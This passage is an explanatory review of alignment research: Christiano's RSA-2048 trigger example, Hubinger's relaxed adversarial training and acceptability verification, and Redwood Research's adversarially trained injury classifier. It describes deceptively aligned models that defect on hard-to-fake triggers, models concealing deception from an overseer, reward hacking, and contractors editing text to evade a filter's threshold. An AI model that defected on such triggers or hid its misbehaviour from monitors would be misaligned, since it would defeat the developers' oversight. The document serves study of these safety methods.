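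Carlsmith is more optimistic about cases where the AI isn't faking good behavior. He imagines an AI that could press a button to get more computing power, which would help it with almost any task. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, and its developers want to be sure it won't press the button when it first meets one. They can train it not to press the button in other situations, leave fans of several other teams out of the training, and then test whether it presses the button when it meets those fans. If it doesn't, and it isn't trying to deceive anyone, there is no particular reason to expect a different result with Dolphins fans.

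Moving from safe to dangerous inputs may be less like moving from one group of fans to another. Real power might change an AI's behaviour in ways that no safe imitation reproduces, especially if its capabilities increase at the same time. Carlsmith is unsure whether any principled method could identify all such effects in advance. He points out that people would face similar uncertainty in choosing a human to trust with the power to take over the world, and he thinks it may not be very hard to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human in that position. But he accepts that safety depends on what the AI actually does, and that doing better than a human might not be good enough.

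## Relaxed adversarial training, Hubinger's proposal of 2019

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that the adversary manages to trigger, and Christiano devised an example that no adversary could trigger in practice. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, in which case it turns on its developers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a factoring contest, and nobody is known to have found its factors. The model can easily check for them by multiplying long numbers in its input and comparing the result with RSA-2048. The adversary would have to find the factors, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time. Similarly, anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those factors from 8,633 alone takes much longer.

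Such a model would almost certainly pass every round of adversarial training. But someone may factor RSA-2048 one day, and the model could then read the factors in news reports or on web pages.

Evan Hubinger addressed this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, written in 2019 after he had worked on it at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He used the term conditional defection for misbehaviour that occurs only under a condition that training is unlikely to reproduce. RSA-2048 is a contrived trigger, but any condition that is easier to check than to create could also work. For instance, a model trained on web text could misbehave only when its input indicates that the year is 2030. Developers can put a false date in a prompt, but the trigger could depend on evidence that is harder to fake, such as long and consistent reports of that year's events.

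A model could also fail only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. In the RSA case, the adversary at least knows that a triggering input exists. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, so the adversary could not even show that the model fails on some possible input.

A simpler approach is to add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the ordinary training loss. Hubinger expected any safe system to include something like this, but he gave three reasons not to rely on it alone. First, it provides only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds when the distribution shifts. Second, a model that plans may learn an objective that differs from its loss function, and its planning skill may carry over to new situations even if the intended objective does not. Third, the model may be deceptively aligned.

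### Pseudo-inputs

In his 2019 post *Worst-case guarantees*, Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a class of inputs instead of producing a specific one. Such a description, called a pseudo-input, might be "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which the adversary can write without factoring the number. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if it would.

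The standard is still acceptable behaviour, which Hubinger suggested might include corrigibility, not deceiving people, or myopia, meaning that the model optimises only for the immediate result of each action. He hoped that developers could stay competitive while using advanced machine learning only for tasks where they have a clear idea of what is acceptable.

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them, and if the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily. These requirements conflict because a richer language of descriptions lets the adversary express more failures but also gives the model more ways to fail. An unrestricted adversary could propose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and even a safe model fails on that description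 because it already includes the failure. Christiano's version therefore has to restrict the language so that it allows descriptions like "an input that contains X" but not ones that assume the failure.

Christiano also proposed helping the adversary by letting it alter the model's internal activations. This idea became the basis of latent adversarial training, which researchers later tested in experiments.

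### The penalty

In the simplest version, the developers rely entirely on an amplified copy of the model, which Hubinger mostly pictured as a person who answers questions with the model's help. They first ask it for a pseudo-input on which the model is especially likely to act unacceptably, then ask whether the model really does act unacceptably on that pseudo-input. The penalty is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

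Hubinger saw two problems with this. Restricting the descriptions might be awkward if developers want the adversary to use very general ones, and a yes-or-no penalty takes no account of how likely a situation is to arise. He replaced it with a product of two probabilities:

L(M) = P( α(x) ) × P( C(M, x) given α(x) ), with x drawn from deployment

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the model in training, and L(M) is the penalty it receives.
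- x is an input the model meets in deployment.
- α (alpha) is the pseudo-input the adversary has chosen. α(x) is true if x fits the description and false if it does not.
- C(M, x) is true if M behaves unacceptably on x.
- P is a probability as estimated by the overseer, Amp(M), which is the amplified version of M.

The first factor is an estimate of how often the described situation will arise in deployment, and the second is an estimate of how often the model will behave unacceptably when it does. The adversary looks for the description that gives the largest product. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

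| Pseudo-input | Chance that an input fits it | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 9 in 100 million |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 1 in 100 | 2 in a million | 2 in 100 million |
| Is a routine request for computer code | 3 in 10 | 1 in a billion | 0.03 in 100 million |

The adversary would choose the RSA description, although that situation is by far the rarest of the three. If the inputs are independent, a failure rate of 9 in 100 million gives about a 59% chance of at least one failure in ten million inputs. If training then reduces the 90% to one in 10,000, the first product falls to 0.001 in 100 million, and the adversary would choose the description about contradictory instructions instead.

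The two factors multiply to give the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour. This product can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, so if the estimates are correct, the penalty can understate the risk but never overstate it. If the three classes in the table do not overlap and include every failure, the total failure rate is 11.03 in 100 million, while the largest product is 9 in 100 million. A pseudo-input that joined the three descriptions with "or" would give the full figure. Hubinger wrote that the penalty equals the total probability only if some pseudo-input picks out exactly the inputs on which the model fails. A commenter corrected him, pointing out that the description only has to cover all the failures and may cover other inputs too.

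The penalty therefore estimates a failure rate in deployment. It averages over inputs, whereas the worst-case formula takes the maximum, so a very rare failure adds almost nothing to it. Unlike a test-set average, it doesn't require anyone to sample inputs, so in principle it can include situations that developers cannot create, provided that the overseer can estimate both probabilities.

Some of these estimates concern pure mathematics, such as whether two given numbers are the factors of RSA-2048. Ordinary probability theory does not handle such questions well, because the answer is already fixed even if nobody knows it. Hubinger suggested that the overseer instead name the price at which it would break even on a contract that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false. That price serves as the probability of A given B.

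The adversary could also propose the description "inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably", which reduces the product to the overseer's direct estimate of the failure rate. Hubinger gave two reasons for still using an adversary. Developers can restrict it to descriptions that make its claims easier to check, and they can train it separately by rewarding it for describing inputs on which the model is likely to fail. He also considered a separate adversary that only proves theorems of the form "if these assumptions hold, there is an input on which the model fails", and that earns more reward for more plausible assumptions. Such a narrow system might be easier to trust, because its inputs might not be rich enough for it to learn complex deception.

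### Hard cases

The simplest hard case is a model that fails rarely and at random. When inputs are iid, Hubinger's formula m/(m + n + 1) keeps the risk low only if the model takes far fewer steps in use (m) than in testing (n). Online learning, in which the model keeps training after release, does not remove this requirement. Steps count as use rather than testing because failures there may be irreversible, and a model that is still learning can take irreversible actions. Even when testing and use are alike, a model might fail specifically on the inputs that matter most, so the harm could be greater than the failure rate suggests.

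Conditional defection is harder because the model is looking for differences between training and deployment, and an iid guarantee would require that none be detectable. Hubinger considered two methods that act on what the model knows about these differences. If the overseer could read the model's beliefs about what training inputs look like, developers could use the model only on inputs it would expect to see in training. They could also train it to forget what it knows. Either method would at best provide an iid guarantee, so the risk of random failure would remain.

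Another hard case is a model that has learned to run its own search or learning process. Even if developers confirm that the model has the right objective and is not deceiving them, they may still have no guarantee about what the search produces. For example, the model might train a policy that is unsafe for the usual reasons. A deceptive model could even choose a search method that tends to produce policies that share its goals.

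A model may also be safe only because it has not yet had enough time to consider its best strategy, or learned enough about its situation, to become deceptive. Hubinger called this suboptimality alignment. The overseer then has to rule out both present deception and every situation that could lead to deception later. Other AI systems that are trying to cause trouble may seek out those situations.

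A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explained why this case is especially hard for the adversary. The adversary has to come up with the condition, while the model only has to recognize it when it occurs, which is usually easier. If the model has already planned around a trigger, an adversary that can read its internals may find the trigger there. In the RSA example, some part of the network must store or compute the number to compare against. But a model that would become deceptive only after further thought has not yet identified the trigger, so there may be nothing to find.

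The last hard case is a model that has learned its own version of the overseer's test. The model could use this version to avoid unacceptable actions, or to predict when the overseer would miss something and misbehave only then. Hubinger thought a record of how the model acquired its version would help the overseer confirm that the model had not built it to deceive.

### Conditions for success

Because the overseer is built from the model it oversees, a corrupt model could produce a corrupt overseer. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. He thought people would probably have to take part in the amplification, at least at first, to make the overseer more capable and better aligned than the model. He also noted that the method does not have to work on every possible model, as long as it prevents training from reaching the models on which it would fail.

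One way to do this is to build the overseer from an earlier version of the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model needs at least 1,001 further training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from the version at step 5,000. At step 6,000, the developers use that overseer to search the 1,000 versions since step 5,000. If a model that becomes unacceptable stays that way, the overseer can find the first unacceptable version in about ten checks by halving the range each time. The developers then return to the version just before it and retrain in a way that fixes the problem. This depends on knowing a safe lower limit on the number of training steps a model needs to learn to deceive its overseer. Hubinger had no way to measure that limit, although he expected better oversight to leave more room for error.

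Even a trustworthy overseer has to be able to do its job, which Hubinger divided into four conditions. Here ε (epsilon) is the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that the developers will tolerate:

1. If the overseer estimates that the probability is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's probability is above ε, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of this.
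3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. There is a model, not too hard to find, for which the overseer can be confident that the probability is below ε.

Under the first condition, the overseer must make accurate estimates about inputs nobody can produce. Hubinger thought this might be feasible because the overseer only needs to know how the model would behave on such inputs, not what they would look like in general. A condition that the model knows nothing about and cannot test should not change its behaviour, so the overseer can concentrate on conditions the model can recognise. Since the overseer is an amplified version of the model, it should know about those too. This argument is weakest for a model that becomes deceptive only after further thought, because such a model does not yet know which condition will matter.

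The second and third conditions are less demanding than they look, because the overseer should be uncertain by default. It only has to remain unconvinced that a bad model is good, not prove that the model is bad. If parts of the model are unreadable, the adversary can propose any failure that the readable parts do not rule out, and that may be enough to keep the overseer's estimate above ε.

The same caution makes the fourth condition, which Hubinger judged the most critical, the hardest to meet. An overseer that rejects every model it cannot understand will also reject some safe ones. The developers therefore need a model that is safe, performs well, is not much harder to train than an unsafe one, and is transparent enough for the overseer to be confident that it is safe. An acceptable model should at least try to make itself understood, but it may not succeed. If no such model exists, either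 the overseer will reject every model or the developers will have to accept a much weaker system.

### The dependence on transparency

Christiano had called the need for a good adversary the most fundamental obstacle. Hubinger's version moves much of the difficulty to the overseer's estimates, which the overseer can make only if it can interpret the model. Pseudo-inputs make it unnecessary to factor RSA-2048, but someone or something must still discover that the model checks for the factors. Hubinger concluded that the method had little chance of working without effective transparency tools, though he thought it should mostly succeed if they were available, with a few caveats.

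The overseer would have to know more about the model than the model knows about itself. Hubinger listed four kinds of information that might help. The overseer could read what the model believes about the world, including knowledge that never appears in its answers. It could learn which factors most influence the model's decisions. It could learn how the model would behave in situations nobody can create. And it could learn what the model is searching for, if the model is searching for good strategies.

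Developers could obtain this information by inspecting the finished model, by rewarding the model during training for being readable, or by designing the network to be easier to read. Hubinger expected to need some combination of these, and he outlined two complete schemes.

In one scheme, the network has separate parts for its world model, its search procedure and its objective. The overseer inspects the network to confirm that each kind of computation takes place in its own part. The overseer then checks that the objective is aligned and that the other two parts are value-neutral, meaning that they do not favour one set of goals over another. This would be much easier than assessing everything the network does.

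In the other scheme, known as microscope AI, the model learns only to predict the world and has no objective. People use transparency tools to read what it has learned, then make the decisions themselves. Hubinger was concerned that this might not be competitive. A commenter doubted that a model could predict accurately without search. To predict Apple's share price on the day of an iPhone launch, a sufficiently good model might have to work out whether Apple's engineers could solve some technical problem, and might search for the solution itself. Another reader suggested that the model might use search and still be passive toward the world, like the early large language model GPT-3, rather than pursue a goal as an agent does. This only partly answers the objection, because the scheme depended on being able to confirm that the model contained no search procedure.

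Hubinger also considered training several models and acting only when they all agree, so that a single good model could block a bad action. But the models would need to differ enough that their chances of being good were fairly independent, and developers would still need some reason to think at least one was good.

Another critic of Christiano's approach argued that a model that devotes only 1% of its thinking to whether it should turn against its developers has many ways to hide that 1%. The critic concluded that the overseer would need to understand the model's thinking completely, and that nothing like current transparency methods could make this possible. Christiano answered similar doubts from Shah by arguing that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training. This narrows the search for those parts but does not make them interpretable.

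### Objections to the method

The most serious objection in the comments was that training against an acceptability check may teach a model to satisfy the check without being acceptable. If the original training would have produced a misaligned model, the added penalty might instead produce a deceptive one whose bad behaviour is harder to detect.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the check does not have to work on a model that is already deceptive, only on the models that precede it in training. Those earlier models are not deliberately trying to fool the overseer, so the only danger is overfitting, in which training happens to produce a model that exploits a flaw in the check. He considered that solvable. He hoped to use the check to enforce a property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia.

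Overfitting can be serious even without a deceptive model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper system that supplies its training signal, and less likely to do so when it is trained toward a goal largely independent of the helper's output. In Hubinger's method, the overseer supplies the training signal by design. The Go programs also give some reason for caution, since training repeatedly fixed their weakness to the rings they were shown but not to others. Hubinger may be right about deliberate deception and still underestimate how many flaws ordinary training can find.

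Matthew Barnett, who summarised the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, questioned whether developers needed to divide models into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. Shah was more sceptical of the division as an actual plan, because he guessed that many forms of intelligent thinking do not fit those categories. Hubinger answered that the division was a fairly minor part of the post. Shah then withdrew his comment because he could not say clearly what was wrong, though he still felt that something was. The objection counts against one of the two transparency schemes and does not affect the penalty itself, but it would rule out the easiest way to find the objective of a model that plans.

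Another commenter noticed a circularity in the penalty. The first factor depends on what deployment will be like, and deployment depends partly on the model that training produces. If the adversary proposes a dangerous situation, training may make that situation less likely to arise. The adversary is then less likely to propose it, training stops correcting for it, and it becomes likely again. The commenter suggested that the overseer could instead estimate what would happen if the developers stopped training and released the current model. This would remove the circularity, although that outcome may be harder or easier to estimate than what will actually happen.

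The same commenter worried that people would have to decide before release what counts as acceptable in future worlds they could hardly understand, even with powerful assistance. One response would be to define acceptable behaviour mostly as continuing to respond properly to human feedback, so that people could postpone many of their judgements. This is close to Christiano's hope for corrigible behaviour.

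### Acceptability verification

In a research agenda written mostly around 2020, Hubinger recast the proposal as acceptability verification. The overseer checks whether the model has some property that would rule out deception, and the penalty depends on how likely the overseer thinks it is that the model has that property. Myopia was again the example he usually had in mind. The overseer no longer considers particular situations, real or described, so pseudo-inputs are unnecessary.

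He used three yes-or-no statements about a model. S means that the model is not catastrophic, A means that it has the chosen property, and O means that the overseer believes it has the property. Two basic conditions connect them:

- If A is true, S is true. The property really does rule out catastrophe.
- If S and O are both true, A is true. The overseer is right about any model that is not catastrophic.

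The second condition makes no demand on the overseer when the model is catastrophic, because Hubinger did not want to rely on an overseer that no deceptive model could fool. Three yes-or-no statements allow eight combinations, and the two conditions exclude three of them. The other five are:

| Kind of model | Not catastrophic (S) | Has the property (A) | Overseer believes it has the property (O) |
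|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe, but the overseer wrongly rejects it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe, but lacks the property | Yes | No | No |
| Catastrophic and detectable | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic and undetectable | No | No | Yes |

Training has to avoid both kinds of catastrophic model. Hubinger therefore required it to start from a model that is not catastrophic, and to pass through a buffer, consisting of the two kinds of model that are safe but rejected, before it could reach a catastrophic one. Whenever training enters the buffer, the penalty must push the model back towards being usable. If the overseer cannot check every training step, the buffer must be wide enough that training cannot cross it between checks.

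Catastrophic models can be dangerous even when the overseer can detect them, because the penalty pushes a model in whatever direction most improves the overseer's opinion of it. If the model is deceptive and bad at hiding it, that direction may be towards hiding it better. From the outside, it would look as if the overseer had found a problem and training had fixed it. Early success could also mislead developers. A weak model may get caught every time it becomes deceptive, but a more capable one might hide its deception from the moment it begins, so that the overseer receives no warning.

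Hubinger advised against having the overseer look for deception directly, because a model that is honest today may become deceptive later, and a deceptive model will work against the search. He also cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave deceptively. The theorem doesn't rule out verifying particular models, and it applies equally to other properties of behaviour, so it is a better argument for choosing models that are easy to check than for checking one property rather than another.

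Two further conditions are that the best usable model must perform nearly as well as the best safe model of any kind, and that the penalty must not make training much harder. The first condition conflicts with the need for a buffer, because a wider buffer provides more warning but rejects more safe models, and the most capable ones may be among them.

The requirement about the starting point may matter more now than it did in 2020. Hubinger thought that a randomly initialised network was very unlikely to be deceptive, since it would know nothing about its own training. He was less sure about training a language model to predict text and trying to make it safe afterwards, which is now the usual way to build a chatbot. A developer who adds the penalty only in the later stage needs some other reason to believe that the first stage did not produce a catastrophic model.

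The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since pursued a related aim by more mathematical means. If its research succeeds, developers could describe the algorithms inside a model while it is training, flag signs of deceptive alignment or reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend), and train against those flags. This would require a precise function for scoring a model's outputs and methods that work on real distributions of inputs, which developers often know only through large numbers of examples. An optional further tool would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons. Hubinger advised developers not to train against flags for deception, so ARC's plan depends on describing the algorithms well enough that a model cannot remove the flag while remaining deceptive.

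## How Redwood Research built its injury classifier

In August 2021, at Christiano's suggestion, the nonprofit alignment laboratory Redwood Research set out to build a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting injured. Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, compared the project to earlier work that used human feedback to train language models to summarise text, except that Redwood was targeting worst-case instead of average performance. He was not sure how literally to take "never", but the team wanted so many "nines" of reliability (99.9% is three nines) that it would have to invent something new to reach them.

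Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, later restated its aim in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under the username dmz (2022). He thought success would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-formalise catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The team could then have removed parts of the method one at a time to learn which mattered. Redwood fell well short of the project's aim.

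### Why an injury stood in for a catastrophe

Shlegeris imagined future developers with a powerful system that must never show a certain behaviour, such as deceiving its creators. They would have a trustworthy but slow way to check for that behaviour, which might be a person examining each output or an amplified overseer of the kind Christiano had described. They would need a much faster substitute, which could reject many harmless outputs as long as it never passed a dangerous one and the system's work stayed about as good as before.

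Redwood used human readers as the slow check on passages of fiction and a classifier as the fast substitute. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) explained that a developer would need both because people might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but could not examine hundreds of millions in deployment.

Injury worked as a stand-in for catastrophe because most readers recognise it, but nobody can write a formula for it. An early version of the classifier failed to flag a story in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, followed by "It had the effect that you'd expect," a sentence with no word for harm. Ziegler told Filan that if a computer could have checked for the catastrophe, the researchers would have been tempted to run the check far more often than anyone could consult a real overseer.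 The task also had to be simple enough for people without special training to judge and for fairly small models to do well.

The choice of injury was otherwise arbitrary. Yudkowsky (2021) pointed out that a filter against characters speaking aloud would pose basically the same problem.

The team needed a definition of injury that its contractors could apply. A completion counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the completion and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries, but damage to skeletons and robots did not. Contractors had to ask about borderline cases such as vampires and the Terminator.

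This classifier's failures were benign in Christiano's terms, because it might misunderstand a sentence but would not deliberately let an injury through. At first, Redwood did not count a missed injury as a failure if the story generator itself had not understood the injury, because the team was mainly interested in AI systems that cause harm intentionally. Shlegeris doubted this exception, since developers might equally want a filter that becomes cautious when it is confused. The 2022 paper's definition of failure does not include it.

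### The generator and the filter

The system continued a three-sentence prompt with one more sentence. Its generator was GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on fan fiction. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa V3, a language model with 304 million parameters. It took the prompt and completion together as input and gave a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score meant injury was more likely.

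The two models produce an output in four steps:

1. The generator writes a completion for the prompt.
2. The classifier scores it.
3. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the system outputs the completion. Otherwise it discards the completion, and the generator writes another.
4. If the classifier has rejected 100 completions, the system outputs nothing.

This procedure is called rejection sampling. Redwood had planned to later use the classifier's scores as a reward to train a generator that needed no filter, but the paper covers only the filtered system.

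The prompts came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fanfiction.net. Few passages in ordinary fan fiction lead to an injury, so the team used simple rules to find more that did for the training data. One rule matched the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and away from food such as bread. The team then replaced the sentence that followed each passage with one from the generator and asked people to label the new sentence.

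More than 100 people labelled the data, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Labellers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether a completion included an injury, and the team treated "unsure" as "yes" in training. Most training examples received only one label. Because injuries were scarce, the team repeated the injurious examples up to five times in training.

Early on, the team mistakenly trained the generator on the first part of the archive in alphabetical order, which affected all of this data. Much of that part was about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character in the prompt was about to give his name, the generator produced "Alex" about 70% of the time, according to Shlegeris. Ziegler told Filan that the ordinary test data might therefore cover a narrow range of injuries, and that a weaker generator might have made it easier for the filtered system to match the unfiltered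 one's quality.

### A strict threshold and its cost

The team set the threshold at about 0.002, so the filter accepted a completion only if the classifier scored the chance of injury below roughly 0.2%. Shlegeris described an early version of the classifier as extremely uncalibrated, with a real chance of injury much lower than the score suggested. The threshold is therefore best understood as a setting for the filter's strictness rather than a reliable probability.

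Ziegler and colleagues recorded a session in which someone edited a passage to lower its classifier score. In the original passage, a man with binoculars thinks he has spotted a survivor in some rubble, and in the completion the narrator had expected to search more than a hundred bodies in one building. The classifier scored this at 0.67, far above its threshold of 0.0021, so the filter would have rejected it. Replacing the binoculars with a rifle and making other small changes lowered the score to 0.27, and further substitutions lowered it to 0.066. Some edits raised the score, including a single change that took it from 0.0059 to 0.072. After 22 minutes the score was 0.0026, still above the threshold, and a minute later it was 0.002, low enough for the filter to accept the passage.

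A low threshold is easy to achieve if quality doesn't matter, since a filter that rejects everything never misses an injury. The team therefore asked contractors to choose the better completion in each pair, with a tie counting as half a win for each. A filtered system as good as the unfiltered generator would score 50%.

The simplest way to measure this is to compare one filtered completion with one unfiltered completion for each of many prompts. However, this method requires new comparisons for every threshold. It also wastes comparisons when the filter would have accepted both completions, because chance alone then decided which one counted as filtered.

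To avoid this, the team collected one set of comparisons between unfiltered completions and reused it for every classifier and threshold. For each prompt, it calculated how often the completions that a given filter would accept had won, counting a tie as half a win. For example, if contractors had compared four pairs and the filter would accept three of the eight completions, one that won, one that tied and one that lost, the prompt would score 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. A prompt scored zero if the filter would accept none of its completions.

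Some prompts rarely produce a completion with a very low score, so the team collected more pairs for those. If r is the share of a prompt's completions that score below 0.0007, the number of pairs was

log(0.1) / log(1 − r), but at least 4 and at most 100

which is the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one such completion. If r is 5%, the formula gives about 45 pairs.

The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for quality stayed above 48%. It then checked the result directly on 5,000 prompts, counting a loss whenever the system failed to produce anything in 100 attempts. The filtered systems scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, so the strict threshold barely reduced quality by this measure.

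The filter was still wasteful, rejecting about a quarter of randomly chosen completions and between 50% and 60% of those the generator proposed during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because difficult prompts take more attempts. For example, if the filter accepts every completion for nine prompts but only one in ten for a tenth prompt, it rejects 9% on average when the generator writes one completion per prompt. If the generator instead keeps trying until it has an accepted completion for each prompt, it needs about 19 attempts, and the filter rejects nine of them, or 47%. For a few prompts, including a harmless recipe for a magic potion, the generator never produced a completion the filter accepted.

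The filter could be this cautious without hurting quality much, mainly because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Filan contrasted this with Go, where a player has to steer towards a win much more precisely. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such a cautious filter would hurt performance more on tasks of that kind. The choice of prompts also helped, since Shlegeris reported that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so injury was easy to avoid on most prompts in the quality test. The contractors also judged only one sentence at a time, and Ziegler suspected that a whole story written under the filter would become rather boring.

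### Three rounds of attack

The team first trained a baseline classifier on the fan fiction data, then attacked it in three rounds. In each round, the team collected text that fooled the current classifier, asked people to label that text, and trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

In the first round, contractors worked without special tools. They wrote a prompt and a completion on a web page and watched the classifier's score change. They could submit the text once it scored below 0.05, a much looser cut-off than the final threshold, if they believed it described an injury. Partway through the round, the team switched the target to a classifier trained on some of the new attacks, to encourage more variety.

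In the second round, the team used GPT-3 to paraphrase the contractors' attacks. They gave it several examples of passages rewritten with new names and details but the same key events. They discarded every paraphrase the classifier rejected and generated more until they had five to ten that it accepted for each original. People then labelled these paraphrases, which takes much less time than writing new attacks.

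For the third round, the team built a rewriting tool. A contractor started with an injurious passage that already existed and tried to lower its score without removing the injury. The tool helped in two ways:

- **Highlighting.** It marked in yellow the words most likely to affect the score. To find them, it calculated how strongly the classifier's output would respond to a small change in its internal representation of each word.
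- **Substitution.** When the contractor clicked on a word, or between two words, the tool listed plausible replacements or insertions. A second language model proposed them, and the tool ranked them by how much each would lower the score.

Contractors could also ignore the suggestions and type whatever they liked. The team retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with this tool.

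| Source of training data | Examples | Share that people labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 166,210 | 10% |
| Unaided contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

By these percentages, only about 6,350 of the 18,910 examples from the three attacks described injuries. Nearly four in five of the paraphrases were harmless, so the classifier had correctly accepted them.

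To compare the rounds fairly, the team trained four final classifiers: the baseline, and one more for each attack added. Each learned from 166,210 examples. Whenever the team added attacks, it removed the same number of fan fiction examples at random, so any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount. It trained 25 versions of each classifier with different random starting points and learning rates, and kept the version that missed the fewest injuries at a strict threshold.

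Contractors could write completions that the generator would almost never produce. Ziegler told Filan that Redwood allowed this because restricting contractors to likely completions would have slowed them down, and because a deceptively aligned generator could deliberately produce an unlikely completion to get past the filter. The set of inputs in the worst-case formula therefore included far more than the generator's usual output.

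The team also tried to train a language model to write attacks, without success. The researchers had no automatic way to tell whether a passage contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for text on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed only because one had wrongly rejected harmless text, and the model's attacks became repetitive.

Shlegeris made the more general argument that any method that can find a classifier's mistakes could also run alongside the classifier in use and prevent them. If a second model detects injuries that the first one misses, for example, the developer can combine the two. An automatic attacker therefore shouldn't be able to reliably produce failures unless it has information the classifier lacks. Filan objected that an attacker could still find passages worth showing to people, whose labels would add new information. Ziegler accepted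 this and thought the team had somewhat overstated its case against automatic attackers.

### Measuring failures on ordinary text

The first test used 100,033 new snippets that were not selected to favour injuries. Each consisted of a prompt and one unfiltered completion. Two people labelled every snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They found injuries in 2,447 snippets. The false negative rate is the share of those 2,447 that a classifier would let through.

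That rate does not directly give the failure rate of the whole system. A prompt that usually leads to injury makes the generator try many times, and each attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. The team could have generated filtered text with each of the four classifiers and labelled it separately, but this would have taken about four times as many labels. Ziegler admitted to Filan that the team had also already collected the unfiltered data before it noticed the problem. It corrected for the problem with a weighted average:

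failure rate ≈ Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x), summed over the test snippets that the classifier accepts

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a prompt and y is its completion.
- c(x, y) is 1 if people labelled the completion injurious and 0 if they did not.
- w(x) is 1 divided by the share of completions for that prompt that the classifier accepts. The team estimated this share from 100 new completions, which needed no human labels.

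If each of the ten imaginary prompts has 100 test snippets, the classifier accepts all 900 snippets for the nine easy prompts and 10 of the 100 for the hard one. If one of those 10 contains an injury, a simple count gives a failure rate of 1 in 910, or 0.11%. In use, however, one output in ten answers the hard prompt, and one in ten of those is injurious, so the true rate is 1%. The formula gives each easy snippet a weight of 1 and each hard one a weight of 10, so the weighted rate is 10 / (900 + 100), or 1%.

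The estimate depends heavily on a few snippets, because a snippet's weight can be as high as 100. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their sample had probably missed some rare failures with large weights, so the real rate could be substantially higher.

Even with perfect weights, this is an average over one distribution of prompts. It can detect failures that occur at a moderate rate in similar text, but the sample size limits how low a rate it can confirm. A classifier that caught all 2,447 injuries could still miss up to about 0.12% of such injuries, at 95% confidence. The test also provides no evidence about unusual text or text chosen to cause a failure.

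### Measuring how hard failures are to find

The second test measured how long contractors needed to fool each final classifier with the rewriting tool. Over 14 days, the team randomly assigned each contractor a different classifier each day, without saying which. Contractors clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. They now had to get below each classifier's strict threshold, though the page rescaled the score so the target still appeared as 0.05. Other contractors checked that the finished passages were injurious. The team divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks. In a smaller experiment, contractors also attacked the first and last classifiers without the tool, to show how much the tool helped.

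Ziegler loosely matched the two tests to two strategies a deceptively aligned model could use. The test on ordinary text is meant to detect rare, random misbehaviour, and the search for failures imitates the change of situation that such a model might wait for before misbehaving. Filan suggested that the model might instead steer events towards a situation it had never met in training and fail only there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable, so the overseer should catch it then. Redwood's tests did not cover this because each involved a single sentence. Filan proposed letting the system write many sentences in a row and checking them all for injuries.

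The time an attacker takes to find a failure is closer to a worst-case measure than the failure rate on ordinary text, because the attacker chooses the input. But no adversarial search, however long, puts an upper limit on the failures that remain, and the time also depends on who is searching. According to dmz, contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the completion injurious, which led them towards borderline cases. People with other habits or incentives might find different failures sooner. A longer search might also only mean that the classifier had learned to recognise this style of attack, much as KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on.

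The team also ran all four classifiers on the successful attacks against each one, to see whether training had removed old weaknesses or created new ones. A classifier fails by definition on every successful attack against it, so only its results on the other three sets are informative. One researcher then rated the severity and clarity of the injury in ten attacks on each classifier, from 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. These ratings help show how serious the remaining failures are, which the timings don't measure, but they are one person's judgement of 40 passages, and the worst failure may not be among them.

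## What the injury classifier experiment showed

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool Redwood's injury classifier. It made no measurable difference on ordinary story prompts, where the filtered system almost never produced an injury even before that training. Redwood presented these results as progress in May 2022, but by September it had concluded that they fell well short of its aim.

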